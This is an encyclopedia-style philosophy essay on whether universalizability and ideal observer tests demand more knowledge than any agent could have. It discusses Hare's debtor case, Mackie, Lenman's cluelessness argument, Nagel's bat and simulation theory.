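# The information objection to impartial moral tests: whether universalizability demands knowledge that no agent could have

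## What an impartial moral test is, and the objection from missing knowledge

An impartial moral test is a way of checking a moral judgement by asking whether the person who makes it could still accept it from the position of everyone it affects. The best-known example is the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. In some of the stricter versions philosophers have built, the judge has to imagine being in each affected person's place, with that person's tastes and fears. In others, the judge is an imagined onlooker who knows everything and takes no side. Both kinds of test need a great deal of information. The information objection is that no finite agent could have that much, and that the tests therefore fail because nobody can use them, or nobody can know their verdicts, or they have no definite verdicts at all.

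Much of the debate concerns R. M. Hare (1919–2002), who taught moral philosophy at Oxford and tried to turn the golden rule into an exact method of argument. He developed this method in *The Language of Morals* (1952), *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981).

### Universalizability

Universalizability is the requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case make the same judgement about every case with the same universal features, regardless of who occupies which role. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, gives the example of a man called Fred. Someone who thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam must also think that she ought to give it herself if she were in exactly Fred's circumstances, with his desires and beliefs. The second case can be imaginary. In a universalizability test, the person making a moral judgement checks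 it by asking whether she can accept it for all such cases, including those in which she has another person's role.

Hare thought that the requirement belongs to the logic of the word "ought", and that anyone who breaks it makes a logical mistake. He had made a similar point about "good" using paintings, an example that Coetzee (1992) discusses in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*. Two paintings can differ only in that one is signed, but nobody can sensibly hold that they differ only in that one is good. If they differ in value, they must also differ in some other way.

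The universalizability requirement settles very little by itself. As LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability*, it only makes people choose between judgements that they cannot hold together without contradicting themselves. A man who thinks that all debtors belong in prison satisfies it, provided he accepts that he would belong there too if he were in debt.

Hare distinguished universal rules from general ones, which are easy to confuse. A rule is universal if it names no individuals and singular if it does, with no degrees in between. Generality is a matter of degree: the wider the class of acts or people a rule covers, the more general and less specific it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the difference with rules about honesty. "Always tell the truth" is more general than "Always give true evidence", which is more general than "Always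 give true evidence on oath", but all three are equally universal because none of them names anybody.

Coetzee also discusses Hare's example of a reason that fails to be universal. Someone says that the British chancellor ought to squeeze the economy because doing so improves Great Britain's balance of payments. If the speaker would reject the same reason for another country in the same situation, the reason depends on one individual, Great Britain, and on Hare's view the "ought" is not a moral one. Replacing the name with a description that any country could meet makes the principle universal, however long the description is.

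A universal principle can be as specific as one likes, so universalizability does not entitle the judge to stop at a description as short as "debtors who do not pay". Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that the principles Hare had in mind may become too detailed for anyone to state in sentences of manageable length. To test such a principle on a real case, the judge has to know whether the case has those details, so the length of the description matters for the information objection.

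Not everyone accepts that moral judgements must be universalizable. Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the critics whom LeMasters discusses, appealed to Sartre's story of a French student who had to choose between leaving to fight under de Gaulle and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that the student might decide on one course and allow that others in his situation could choose the other without blame. The information objection is separate from this dispute, because one can accept that moral judgements are universalizable and still doubt that anybody knows enough to test one.

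### The debtor case

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare showed what he called the "bare bones" of his method with a story about three people. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to collect their debts by sending debtors to prison. A has not paid, and B asks himself whether he ought to send A to prison.

B wants to put A in prison. If he says only "Let me put A into prison", he commits himself to nothing about anybody else. But if he says that he ought to put A in prison because A will not pay, universalizability requires him to accept that anyone in his position ought to jail a debtor who does not pay. C is in that position, and C's debtor is B, so B has to accept that C ought to put B in prison.

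The argument needs one more step, because people often agree that something unpleasant ought to happen to them and do nothing to bring it about. Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely accepts one also accepts an imperative. If B accepts "C ought to put me in prison", he must also accept "Let C put me in prison", which he cannot sincerely do because he dreads prison. He must therefore give up the judgement about C, and with it the judgement that he ought to jail A.

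Hare compared this to testing a scientific hypothesis. B's principle is the hypothesis, and B works out what follows from it in a particular case. The difference is that B rejects the principle because of a desire rather than an observation.

Hare himself described several ways B could escape the argument. According to LeMasters, Hare thought that B could use "ought" without meaning it universally, or without meaning it as a guide to action, but only by leaving the moral discussion. B could also decline to make any moral judgement about the matter, since the argument rules out one judgement without requiring another. He could be what Hare called a fanatic, so devoted to the principle that debtors belong in prison that he is willing to go there himself. Or he could claim that his case differs from A's in some way that matters, which Hare thought the most likely move.

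The last of these looks open to abuse, because a rule that names nobody can still fit only one man. B might propose that only creditors with his birthday and his limp may jail their debtors. Hare answered by having B imagine owing money to a creditor with that same birthday and limp. If B cannot accept going to prison in that case, restricting the rule this way does not help him.

None of these escapes depends on what B knows. His knowledge starts to matter when we remove C from the argument, which can do without him. Hare held that B need only consider a hypothetical case in which he is in A's position. This extends the argument to creditors who owe nothing to anybody, and without it the method would be of little use. It also changes what B has to find out. With a real C, B could consult only his own dread of prison. In the hypothetical case he has A's characteristics, including A's wants,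 as well as A's position, so his own feelings about prison may mislead him badly. A may panic in closed rooms, or he may have spent twenty years in barracks and mind a month in a cell less than selling his tools.

Hare also insisted that B ask what he says now, as himself, about the case in which he has A's place. If B asked instead what he would say if he were A, he could dismiss the answer as an opinion that he does not actually hold. B can hardly answer Hare's question without some idea of what prison would be like for A. According to LeMasters, Hare thought the argument requires the facts of the case, the logic of "ought", the inclinations of the people involved, and enough imagination to give those inclinations proper weight.

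*Moral Thinking* makes the demand stricter. Hare's condition of full representation requires the judge to know what each affected person's situation is like for that person, including how strong that person's preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that a judge who feels a preference less intensely than the other person does has not fully represented the situation. Hare had come to think that the answer depends on which preference is stronger, A's wish to stay out of prison or B's wish to have his money, so B needs to know both that A would suffer and how much.

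### Two theories that rely on such tests

Hare called his theory universal prescriptivism, after the two features of "ought" that the debtor case relies on. Its most ambitious claim is that a judge who universalizes, and who understands what everyone affected wants and how badly, will end up prescribing whatever best satisfies those preferences on balance, with equal preferences counting equally. This is a form of utilitarianism. The step from knowing another person's preference to giving it weight oneself relies on a further principle, which Coetzee describes as new in 1981. Hare also claimed that people with a perfect command of logic and of the facts would in practice have to agree in their moral judgements. He did not suppose that anybody has such a command, and he used the name "archangel" for an imaginary reasoner who does.

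Ideal observer theory assigns the judging to an imagined observer instead of the agent. This observer has full information, impartiality and consistency, and its reactions settle what is right. As Kawall (2006) puts the view in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, and the approval makes it right. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence in 1952, and Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his remark that any plausible account of the observer will be "a partial description of God". Many philosophers count David Hume and Adam Smith as ancestors of the theory, though the label is controversial for both, and Smith's "impartial spectator" is much more human than Firth's observer. Supporters disagree about how much the observer has to know. Some require only all the facts about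 the case in hand, while others, including Firth, require omniscience.

The theory is attractive because it allows moral opinions to be correct or mistaken without requiring peculiar moral facts for them to match. It also explains why people facing a hard decision look for advice from someone who is well informed and has no stake in it.

Kawall counts Hare's archangel as an ideal observer, so Hare's theory overlaps with ideal observer theory. But the two require different kinds of knowledge. In the debtor case, B runs the test himself and lacks knowledge of A. Under ideal observer theory, B need not run the test, but he has to work out how a being who knows vastly more than he does would react, without being able to ask it.

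### The objection and its three versions

Kawall collects many complaints about missing knowledge. Linda Zagzebski finds it hard to imagine being omniscient, and harder still to imagine how one would then respond. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining what shaped Hume's moral theory, writes that we have neither the knowledge nor the psychological equipment to take up the observer's position. He adds that because we cannot anticipate the observer's reactions either, people who earnestly tried to follow her would still have no common standard. Donna Haraway dismisses the idea as "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Hare makes a related concession about his own method in *Moral Thinking*, that nobody making a moral judgement can find out all the facts.

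Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. A universalizability test gives a correct verdict only under full representation.
2. No finite agent achieves full representation.
3. A test that no agent can complete cannot be what morality consists in, and it cannot be what guides us.
4. Therefore universalizability tests are neither what morality consists in nor what guides us.

The first two premises need rewording for ideal observer theory. The correct verdict is the one the observer would reach with full information, and no finite agent has that information.

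The case for premise 1 is that a small gap in the judge's knowledge can reverse the verdict. Suppose B needs his money badly and believes A would find a month in prison merely dull. He may conclude that he can accept the imprisonment even for the case in which he is in A's place. If A would be terrified, B's conclusion is wrong, and he cannot detect the mistake from his reasoning alone.

Premise 2 becomes stronger as more people are affected. B has to consider only one debtor, but a legislator deciding whether the law should allow imprisonment for debt has to consider every debtor and creditor in the country, their families, and everyone who would find it harder to borrow if lenders could no longer threaten them with prison.

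Premise 3 combines two claims that many philosophers separate. One is about the standard, which is what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. The other is about the decision procedure, which is the method an agent follows to decide what to do. Someone can accept the premise about decision procedures and reject it about standards.

Premise 2 is also ambiguous. An agent might fall short of full representation because the task is too much for him, because he cannot learn the facts, or because there are no definite facts to represent. The objection therefore has three versions.

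The practical version of the objection is that nobody can carry out the test. B, for example, has a poor memory, a business to run and a decision to make by Friday. Marilyn Friedman, as quoted by Kawall, makes this kind of criticism when she says that appeals to an ideal observer can give us real insight into moral questions only if they describe ways of reflecting that human beings are capable of. A defender could answer that people can carry out the test well enough, but would then have to say how much representation is enough, and why an incomplete one would not lead people to a wrong verdict that they believe is right. Alternatively, the defender could answer that nobody has to carry out the test because it was never meant as a method for making decisions, but would then have to explain how it is connected with the methods that people do use.

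The epistemic version is that nobody can know the test's verdict. This is a stronger claim, because we can often know how a procedure would come out without running it. Anyone can tell that the product of two enormous odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. The critic must therefore rule out shortcuts of that kind as well, and the remark that we cannot even anticipate the observer's reactions is an attempt to do so. The defender has to produce a shortcut. He must point to evidence that B can get, such as what A tells him and how other prisoners have fared, and give some reason to think that judgements based on it agree with the complete test often enough to count as knowledge. He should also say in which kinds of case they do, since the debtor and the legislator may not be in the same position.

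According to the conceptual version of the objection, there is no determinate verdict to know, so even an archangel would be no better off than B. Rønnow-Rasmussen reports a 1965 argument by C. C. W. Taylor that nothing would count as a situation in which Smith was Napoleon, and so nobody can imagine one. If Taylor is right, "the case in which B is A" does not describe any situation.

Another doubt is whether the strengths of preferences can always be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, does not do it, and another who does the same thing without any conscious wish to. There may be no answer to which of them has the stronger preference. The same entry also suggests that what someone would want if indefinitely informed "would seem undeterminable". This supports the conceptual version of the objection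 if there is no fact of the matter, but only the epistemic version if there is a fact that nobody can discover.

More data about A will not help a defender answer this version of the objection. The defender must show that different people's preferences have strengths on a common scale, and either that exchanging roles makes sense or that the test can do without it. A defender of ideal observer theory must also show that full information would lead to one reaction rather than several incompatible ones.

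If the conceptual version is correct, the other two follow, since nobody can reach or know a verdict that does not exist. The implication does not run the other way. B may be unable to carry out the test and still know how it would come out. There may also be a truth about how it would come out that nobody will ever know. A critic who shows only that B is short of time and that A is hard to read has not ruled this out.

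## The facts a universalizability test has to be given

How much B has to find out about A depends on how much of A he must take on when he imagines changing places. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie distinguished three possibilities, which he presented as stages of universalization. *Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984) includes an exchange between Mackie and Hare on the subject.

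### Mackie's three stages

Universalizing may mean only that the judge ignores who is who. *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?* (Meilaender, 1980) illustrates this with Mackie's ascetic, who may not say that certain pleasures are wrong for him but fine for other people. This requirement rules out very little, since a strong man who believes in ruthless competition can want everybody to live by it because he expects to win. B needs few facts to apply it. He has to check that his principle names nobody, that A is a debtor who has not paid, and that he would apply the same principle to himself.

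A judge who goes further puts himself in the other person's place but keeps his own tastes. The strong man now asks what life in a harshly competitive world would be like if he were weak, and whether he would want that life. If he would still rather look after himself than live on charity, his principle passes the test. B asks how he would react to a month in the debtors' prison. He needs facts about the prison, such as how cold it is and what happens to a prisoner's shop while he is inside. He also has to predict his own reactions, which he may get wrong, but he doesn't need to know anything about A's mind.

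At Mackie's last stage the judge takes on the other person's preferences, values and ideals as well. The strong man can no longer appeal to his own taste for self-reliance, since the weak man may not share it. B has to know how A would feel about prison, which may depend on A's ideals as much as on his fears. A might think, for example, that an honest man should go to prison rather than beg from his relatives. Hare's full representation belongs to this stage, and it also requires B to get the strength of each preference right.

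If B has to take on other people's tastes, the work also increases with the number of people affected. Suppose the prison holds three hundred debtors under the same rules. B would have to learn about all three hundred, whereas if he kept his own tastes, he would need to imagine himself as a prisoner there only once, and the result would cover everyone in the same circumstances.

Meilaender thinks the logic of moral language can plausibly require B only to ignore who is who, and adds that Mackie had doubts even about that. He regards the last stage as a substantive moral position, perhaps useful for political compromise among people with different ideals but a poor foundation for morality.

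Hare can answer that A's wants, like his debts, are features of his situation, so B's principle has to cover the imaginary case in which B has both. This seems right, but it shows only that B must have a view about that case, not that A's wants must decide what the view is. The strong man can say that he prescribes competition even for a world in which he is weak and hates competing. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that in *Freedom and Reason* Hare relied here on the empirical assumption that few people would go on prescribing something once they knew what its victims wanted. The principle he added in *Moral Thinking* was meant to replace this assumption.

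Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, finds a gap at the same point in Hare's argument. Hare first proposes effects on people's preferences as candidates for the features that matter, and a few pages later he treats them as the features that do matter. Munzer does not see how the logic of moral words excludes a rival proposal, such as that what matters about an act is whether God can accept it. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, concedes to Mackie that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian, but thinks Hare can reach utilitarianism by adding some of Mackie's own arguments.

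If Mackie is right, premise 1 of the information objection does not follow from universalizability itself. A universalizability test needs full representation only if the judge has to take on other people's tastes and weigh them. This does little to help Hare, because his method needs that more demanding stage to rule out the strong man.

### Which features count

Even a judge who only sets aside who the people are must know which features of a case matter, because he has to judge like cases alike. A differs from every other debtor in endless ways, including his age, his trade, how he lost the money and the colour of his front door. B could never finish listing them all, and if he lists only some, he may leave out the one that matters.

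Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses several philosophers who think the choice of description is a serious problem for Hare. David Norton argued in 1980 that universalizability cannot work as a criterion without a standard way of describing acts. In Kenneth Milkman's 1982 example, a student's friend offers him a copy of the exam he is about to sit, and will be terribly hurt if the student does not use it. The student concludes that he ought to use the copy if he thinks of not using it as insulting a friend, but that he ought not to if he thinks of using it as cheating. Both descriptions are true and neither principle names anybody, so he can apparently pick whichever suits him. There is a similar difficulty with Kant's test of maxims, and Onora O'Neill asks only for strategies that pick out morally significant descriptions from the many true ones.

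Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that both of the student's descriptions are incomplete. The student knows that he would be cheating and that refusing would hurt his friend, so he has to ask whether he ought to cheat to avoid hurting a friend. He cannot rationally set aside one of his beliefs to get the verdict he wants. He must then consider what it is like to be the friend and to be the people he would cheat.

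This answers Milkman's complaint that the test gives two verdicts, but only by adding detail to the description, and more detail could change the verdict again. For example, the friend may have stolen the exam from a teacher who will lose her job over it. The test now gives a single verdict, but the student may not have enough facts to know what it is.

Hare denied that anyone could pick out the relevant features neutrally before making the moral judgement, because treating a feature as relevant already means accepting a principle that mentions it. An archangel would know all the facts, but human beings have to choose which ones to attend to, and someone with no moral principles to guide the choice has to start by guessing. B takes a feature that might matter, forms a principle that mentions it, and asks whether he can accept that principle for the case where he is the debtor.

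A creditor deciding whether to jail his debtor, A, might first ask whether he can accept that creditors ought to jail debtors with green front doors and let the others off. He imagines owing money behind a green door and finds that he dreads prison as much as ever, so he counts the door's color as irrelevant. Then he hears that A has a small daughter with nobody else to feed her. He imagines being in prison with the child outside and finds that he minds much more, so he counts the daughter as relevant.

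Hare compared the procedure to chess. A player notices that taking a bishop would cost him his queen, which matters because giving up a queen for a bishop is generally a bad idea. Roger Paden objected in 1988 that chess players can judge their principles by the rules and by the aim of winning, while the moral thinker has no such aim unless he brings in a moral conviction, which Hare forbids. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that chess has no fixed aim either, since some people play for a draw and he himself tries to let beginners win.

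That does not quite answer the objection, because a player who is trying to lose still has an aim and can judge his moves by it. A better reply is that in Hare's method, wants determine which facts are relevant. B disregards the door and takes the daughter into account because of how he would feel in A's place. But if so, B must know something about A's wants before he can find out which other facts are relevant.

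B must also have come across the facts. As Rønnow-Rasmussen reads Hare, a fact is relevant for someone if knowing it would change what he prefers. B therefore cannot dismiss a fact he has never heard of, since he would have to know it to find out whether it changes his preferences. If nobody mentions the daughter, he could guess about doors and trades for weeks and never think of her.

Hare thought it irrational to ignore available relevant facts or to neglect relevant information that one could easily get, and he held that someone who has taken account of the available relevant facts has done all the fact-finding rationality requires. This applies to any choice. For example, a visitor to Egypt who accepts coffee without asking what kind it is may get Turkish coffee, which he has never tried and will dislike. Moral choices need more facts, because the person choosing has to accept the same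 treatment for the case in which he is the one receiving it.

Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it hard to say which facts are available. If a journal in a language he cannot read contains an argument that interests him, he should telephone a friend who knows both the language and the article. If he has no such friend, it is unclear whether he should search the town for someone who reads the language, or learn it himself. We also can't count only the facts he has when he decides, because it can be irrational to decide today when he will have the facts tomorrow. If A's brother is coming on Monday and may pay the debt, B should ask himself why he has to decide by Friday.

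Limiting the search to available facts makes the test feasible, at least in simple cases. But it does not guarantee the verdict B would reach with all the facts, which is the verdict premise 1 was about. B can be perfectly rational and still jail a man he would have released if he had known about the daughter.

### Winch's doubt

Some choices stay hard even when the facts are known. Peter Winch discussed one in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), taken from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy, a young sailor, strikes and kills an officer who has falsely accused him of plotting mutiny. Captain Vere believes that Billy is morally innocent but condemns him to death under naval law.

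Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, reports that Winch said he himself could not have done what Vere did, but that Vere had in a sense acted rightly for a person who saw the situation as a participant. Winch held that one man can correctly say an act is right for him while another, in a relevantly similar situation, correctly says it is wrong for him. He did not mean that thinking an act right makes it so. Thomas finds the example compelling but also believes that moral reasons are impartial, and he tries to reconcile the two. He shares Winch's doubt that universalizability is much use to someone deciding what to do.

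Gilbert, a critic of Hare whom Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, made a similar complaint in 1972 about the painter Gauguin, who left his wife and children. On Gilbert's view, someone who wonders whether Gauguin did well isn't helped by hearing that, if he did, so did anyone like him in a similar situation. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that Gilbert has left out half of Hare's method. The judge must also be ready to prescribe the act universally, and therefore for the case in which Gauguin abandons him. This is a good answer about Gauguin, because it gives the judge a reason to consider what Gauguin's wife and children wanted. It does less for Vere, because he and Winch both already know what hanging would mean for Billy and what the crew might do if Vere let him off.

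A defender of universalizability can say that Vere and Winch differ in character, and that character is a feature of the case like any other, so anyone with Vere's character and commitments ought to do what Vere did. Meilaender considers this kind of argument in discussing Captain Oates, the explorer who walked out of his tent in the Antarctic to die. W. D. Hudson, defending Hare, thought Oates would have blamed anyone in his position who failed to do the same. Meilaender thinks Oates might at most have blamed people who shared his ideals, ranked them as he did and had committed themselves to the same way of life.

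A principle limited to people who rank their ideals in a certain way is still universal. But a man trying to decide cannot apply it until he knows how he ranks his own ideals, and in a hard choice he may find this out only by choosing. Knowing more about other people would not give him this knowledge. Winch described such a decision as finding out something about oneself.

Meilaender contrasts Oates's sacrifice with a case in which Oates kills his companions to make the food last. We would condemn that without asking about anybody's ideals. Meilaender concludes that universalizability applies to certain basic duties and leaves people free to choose their own way of life. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that judging the murder requires much less information. We can condemn the killing while knowing hardly anything about Oates, but we would have to know what he was like to say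 that anyone like him ought to have walked out of the tent.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Hare thought that choosing rationally involves finding out what "actual differences in the future history of the world" each choice would make. In 1988, Russell Hardin, whom Rønnow-Rasmussen cites, listed three obstacles to calculating consequences: we lack the information, we lack theories of what causes what, and our minds could not do the calculation anyway.

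James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we can never know most of the effects of what we do. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, which makes possible Adolf Hitler's birth two thousand years later. The bandit could not have known this, and our own acts have similarly unforeseeable effects, because anything that affects who has children, or when, affects who will exist later, and the differences multiply with each generation. If B sends A to prison for a month, A's next child will almost certainly be a different person from the one he would otherwise have had.

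Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on their consequences, and Hare's utilitarianism is one form of it. Full representation makes the difficulty worse, because B would have to take on the tastes of people in later generations, many of whom will exist only if he decides one way.

Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this ignorance need not trouble someone who is deciding what to do. B has no more reason to think that jailing A will eventually produce a tyrant than that releasing him will. These unknown effects therefore cancel when B works out the expected value of each choice, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. He can decide by the effects he can foresee. The reply helps him decide, but he still does not know which choice will turn out best, so he does not know which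 is right if the standard is what actually happens.

Lenman had considered an answer of this kind and distrusted the rule behind it, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule does lead to contradictions if applied without restriction. Greaves defends it only where the evidence for the two sides is symmetrical, and in a case like B's it is hard to see what B could reasonably think except that the two are equally likely.

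In other cases there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is charitable spending. Saving lives may change the size of a population, and there are arguments that this is good in the long run and arguments that it is bad. A legislator considering whether to abolish imprisonment for debt has the same problem. Lenders may lend less, which could hold back trade for decades, but borrowers who no longer fear prison may start more businesses, which could increase it. If these effects cancelled exactly, a small extra benefit on one side, such as a slightly cheaper court system, would settle the question, but it plainly does not. The epistemic version of the objection is therefore much stronger in the legislator's case than in B's.

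### Closing a hospital ward

The amount of work can defeat a judge even if she leaves out the distant future and can get every fact she asks for. Suppose an official has to decide about a hospital ward. She has three options: close it, keep it open, or open it only on weekdays. The decision affects 10,000 people, including patients, relatives, staff and those who would wait longer at other hospitals. Each option has five possible outcomes, depending on such things as how many nurses leave. To represent every person's situation under every outcome of every option, she has to consider

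3 × 10,000 × 5 = 150,000 positions.

At ten minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years if she works 2,000 hours a year. These figures are invented, but they are modest for a public decision.

The total is so large mainly because she has to adopt everyone's preferences. If she kept her own, she could group people by their circumstances, putting together, for example, dialysis patients who live an hour away and have no car. Forty such groups would give her 3 × 40 × 5 = 600 positions, which she could work through in 100 hours. She could also save time by estimating people's preferences from a sample, but then she would no longer be representing each person.

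The count supports only the practical version of the objection, since 25,000 hours is a finite amount of work. Twenty-five officials could share it and finish in about six months. But each would have represented only 400 people, and Hare's method requires one judge who has represented everybody. The others could send her reports, but she could read that a patient dreads the closure without knowing what it would be like to be him.

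The count also depends on the assumption that ten minutes is enough. Munzer argues that Hare underestimated how difficult this kind of thinking is. Finding out what people prefer, and how strongly, can take laborious investigation, and sometimes the judge has to understand people very different from her. If the official has never been seriously ill, she could spend a whole day imagining herself as a frightened patient and still misjudge his preferences.

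## Whether one person can know what it is like to be another

Hare would have required the hospital official to know more than that a patient is frightened. In *Moral Thinking* he held that a person does not know what an act will be like for its victims unless she knows what it is like to suffer as they will. He applied the same requirement to preferences in general in that book, and in *Hare and Critics* (1988) he wrote that the judge has to feel each preference as intensely as the person who has it.

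B could know three different things about A. He could know that A would rather sell his tools than spend a month in prison, which A can tell him. B could know what it is like to panic in a locked cell, which is harder to learn from a letter if he has never experienced it. He could also see the situation as A does. A may see the prison as the place where his father died, and B as a former friend who has turned on him.

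A person can have any one of these without the others. A nurse knows that a man with a kidney stone desperately wants to be rid of it, though she has never had one. A former prisoner knows what the cells are like, but if he found his month there restful, he does not see prison as A does. A biographer can work out from letters how a general saw a battle without knowing what it is like to be under fire.

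Hare wanted the judge to imagine having the experience, but he did not think that imagination tells her what other people feel. Lars Bergström objected in 1982 that we have no guarantee that our imagination is accurate. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that Hare agreed and called imagination "a very common source of error". On Hare's account, B remembers his own past feelings and expects to feel much the same in similar conditions. He learns about A's feelings from what A tells him, or by analogy, since A has a similar body and is in a situation B can compare with his own. B then uses imagination to bring to mind what he has found out.

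Hare assumed, without arguing for it, that there is an answer to someone who doubts that other people have minds, because almost every part of philosophy needs one. That seems fair, since the same doubt would undermine nursing and friendship as much as moral argument. Arguments that accept other minds but deny that we can understand minds unlike our own by analogy are more troubling for Hare.

### Experiences unlike one's own

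The best-known of these arguments comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. A man can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in his mouth. Nagel argued that this tells the man only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. To imagine that, he has only the resources of his own mind.

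Nagel thought the same difficulty arises between human beings. He could not know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person could not know what his is like. But he also thought that many individuals can share a type of point of view, and that one of them can often say correctly what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough.

This makes the difficulty a matter of degree. B and A are both grown men who have been frightened before. The legislator will understand some debtors less well than others, and any animals her law affects least of all. Harry Silverstein went further in 1974, when he claimed that imagining oneself in the role of a person with very different interests and desires was as unintelligible as imagining oneself to be an animal. Nagel's argument does not support this, because even a person with very strange desires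 usually has human senses and fears.

Nagel also believed that there are facts about the bat's experience even if no human could understand them. His argument therefore supports the epistemic version of the information objection, not the conceptual one. He hoped that people might find ways to describe experiences to those who cannot have them, and he expected these descriptions to capture an experience's structure better than its quality. This matters for Hare because the strength of an experience seems to be part of its structure. Someone born deaf cannot learn from a description how a trumpet sounds, but she can learn that it is louder than a flute and that her neighbour cannot bear it.

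L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary life has similar limits, because people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, is a minor example. Other experiences also change what a person cares about, as having a first child often does. Paul concluded that a woman cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her, because she does not know how good or bad she would find it and cannot assume that she would still want the things she wants now.

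If people cannot do this for their own futures, B may do no better with A. Suppose B has no children. When he imagined being in prison with a small daughter outside, he minded enough to count the daughter as relevant, but he may have imagined a much milder feeling than a father would have.

Elizabeth Harman replied to this kind of argument in 2015, arguing that even if a woman cannot imagine motherhood, she can rely on what other people tell her about how valuable it is. This seems right, because we can sometimes know how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. Nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be terrible, and Paul allows for such cases. Testimony helps less when people who have had the experience disagree about it, as parents do.

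B also has an advantage over Paul's prospective mother, who cannot question her future self. He can ask A how it feels to be parted from his daughter. But A has never been to prison, so he may be mistaken about how he will feel there, and B might learn more from former prisoners.

### Changing places

In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), Iris Marion Young objected to the very attempt to imagine being another person. She criticised Seyla Benhabib's view that moral respect requires people to be willing to reverse perspectives with one another. Young thought that they cannot do so, because each person's standpoint comes from a particular history and from particular relations to others. For example, part of A's position is that he has to deal with B, his creditor. When B imagines being A, he may picture a more reasonable creditor than the one A knows.

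Young also thought that trying to imagine another person's life could do harm, especially when the people doing the imagining have more power. Her example was Oregon's plan to ration publicly funded health care. In a telephone survey, many able-bodied people who tried to imagine using a wheelchair said they would rather be dead. Young thought they had projected their own fears onto disabled people, most of whom consider their lives well worth living. The federal government rejected the first version of the plan in 1992, saying it discriminated against disabled people.

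The argument from history proves less than Young wanted. B cannot have lived A's life, but a biographer can understand a good deal about how a general saw things without having lived his. Young did not deny that people can understand one another. She wanted them to ask questions, listen, and remember that they will not have understood everything. Hare could accept this as advice about where B should get his knowledge. They disagree about what B should do next, since Hare wants him to then imagine being in A's place.

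Some critics think that this last step makes no sense. Taylor argued that there is no such situation as Smith's being Napoleon. He had no objection to Smith's imagining what he himself would feel in Napoleon's situation, or what Napoleon felt in it, but he thought that Hare needed Smith to imagine being Napoleon. Don Locke made a similar complaint in 1968. He said that the principle that wives ought to obey their husbands would apply to him if he were a wife, but that he could not satisfy that condition.

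Hare's reply depends on the word "I". The name "Smith" picks out a man with certain properties, so supposing that Smith has all of Napoleon's properties instead may be contradictory. "I" ascribes no such properties to anyone and just refers to whoever uses it. Hare remarked that people would understand a notice on a stove that read "I am hot". Smith can therefore think "if I were in Napoleon's precise situation" without contradicting himself. Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts this reluctantly, because it leaves open what makes someone the same person.

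The reply led Hare to an odd claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that he could consider situations in which he was a mountain or a tree, although there would be no point, since he could not care what happened to him then. The entry suggests that it would have been more like Hare to say that we can imagine being Napoleon, in the sense of imagining what it was like to be him. Imagining this could be enough to give someone mixed feelings about Waterloo. B can know what A feels through the same kind of imagining. The puzzle about "I" arises only later, when B has to prescribe for a case in which he himself is the debtor.

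### Simulation and partial knowledge

In *Simulation and Interpersonal Utility* (1995), Alvin Goldman tried to explain how imagining could give people knowledge of each other. He proposed that we often use our own minds as models of other people's. B pretends to have A's beliefs and desires, lets his own mind react to them, and attributes the reaction to A. B does not need a theory of fear to attribute fear to A, just as an engineer with a model aeroplane and a wind tunnel does not need to calculate the airflow.

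Simulation works only if the beliefs and wants that B pretends to have match A's, B's mind responds to them as A's would, and B keeps his own wants from affecting the result. Goldman held that a reliable process can give people knowledge even if they cannot prove that it is reliable. If human minds are similar enough, B may know what A feels by simulating him.

Simulation fails in the cases that worried Nagel and Paul, where B has no experience to draw on in imagining the other person's. But it may fail only partly. B has never panicked in a cell, but he has been afraid, and he may once have been stuck in a cellar. Nagel mentioned blind people who detect objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and suggested that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

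Hare's condition requires exact knowledge, but approximate knowledge is often enough to reach the verdict, because the verdict depends on which preference is stronger. Suppose strengths can be measured on a common scale, and A's dread of prison is between five and ten times as strong as B's wish for his money. B does not need to know where in that range it falls. He needs precision only when the two preferences are nearly equal, and then a wrong decision does little harm, because the preference he frustrates is only slightly stronger than the one he satisfies.

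The official has less room for error, because her mistakes can add up. Suppose 4,000 patients each want the ward kept open with a strength of 5, for a total of 20,000, and the preferences of everyone who would gain from closing it total 18,000. If she underestimates every patient's preference by 15 percent, she gets 17,000 and closes the ward. Her error about each patient is less than one unit, but the wrong decision loses 2,000 units, equal to the full preferences of 400 patients. If she underestimated some patients and overestimated others, most of her mistakes would cancel. It therefore matters a great deal whether people tend to err in one direction when they imagine the lives of others.

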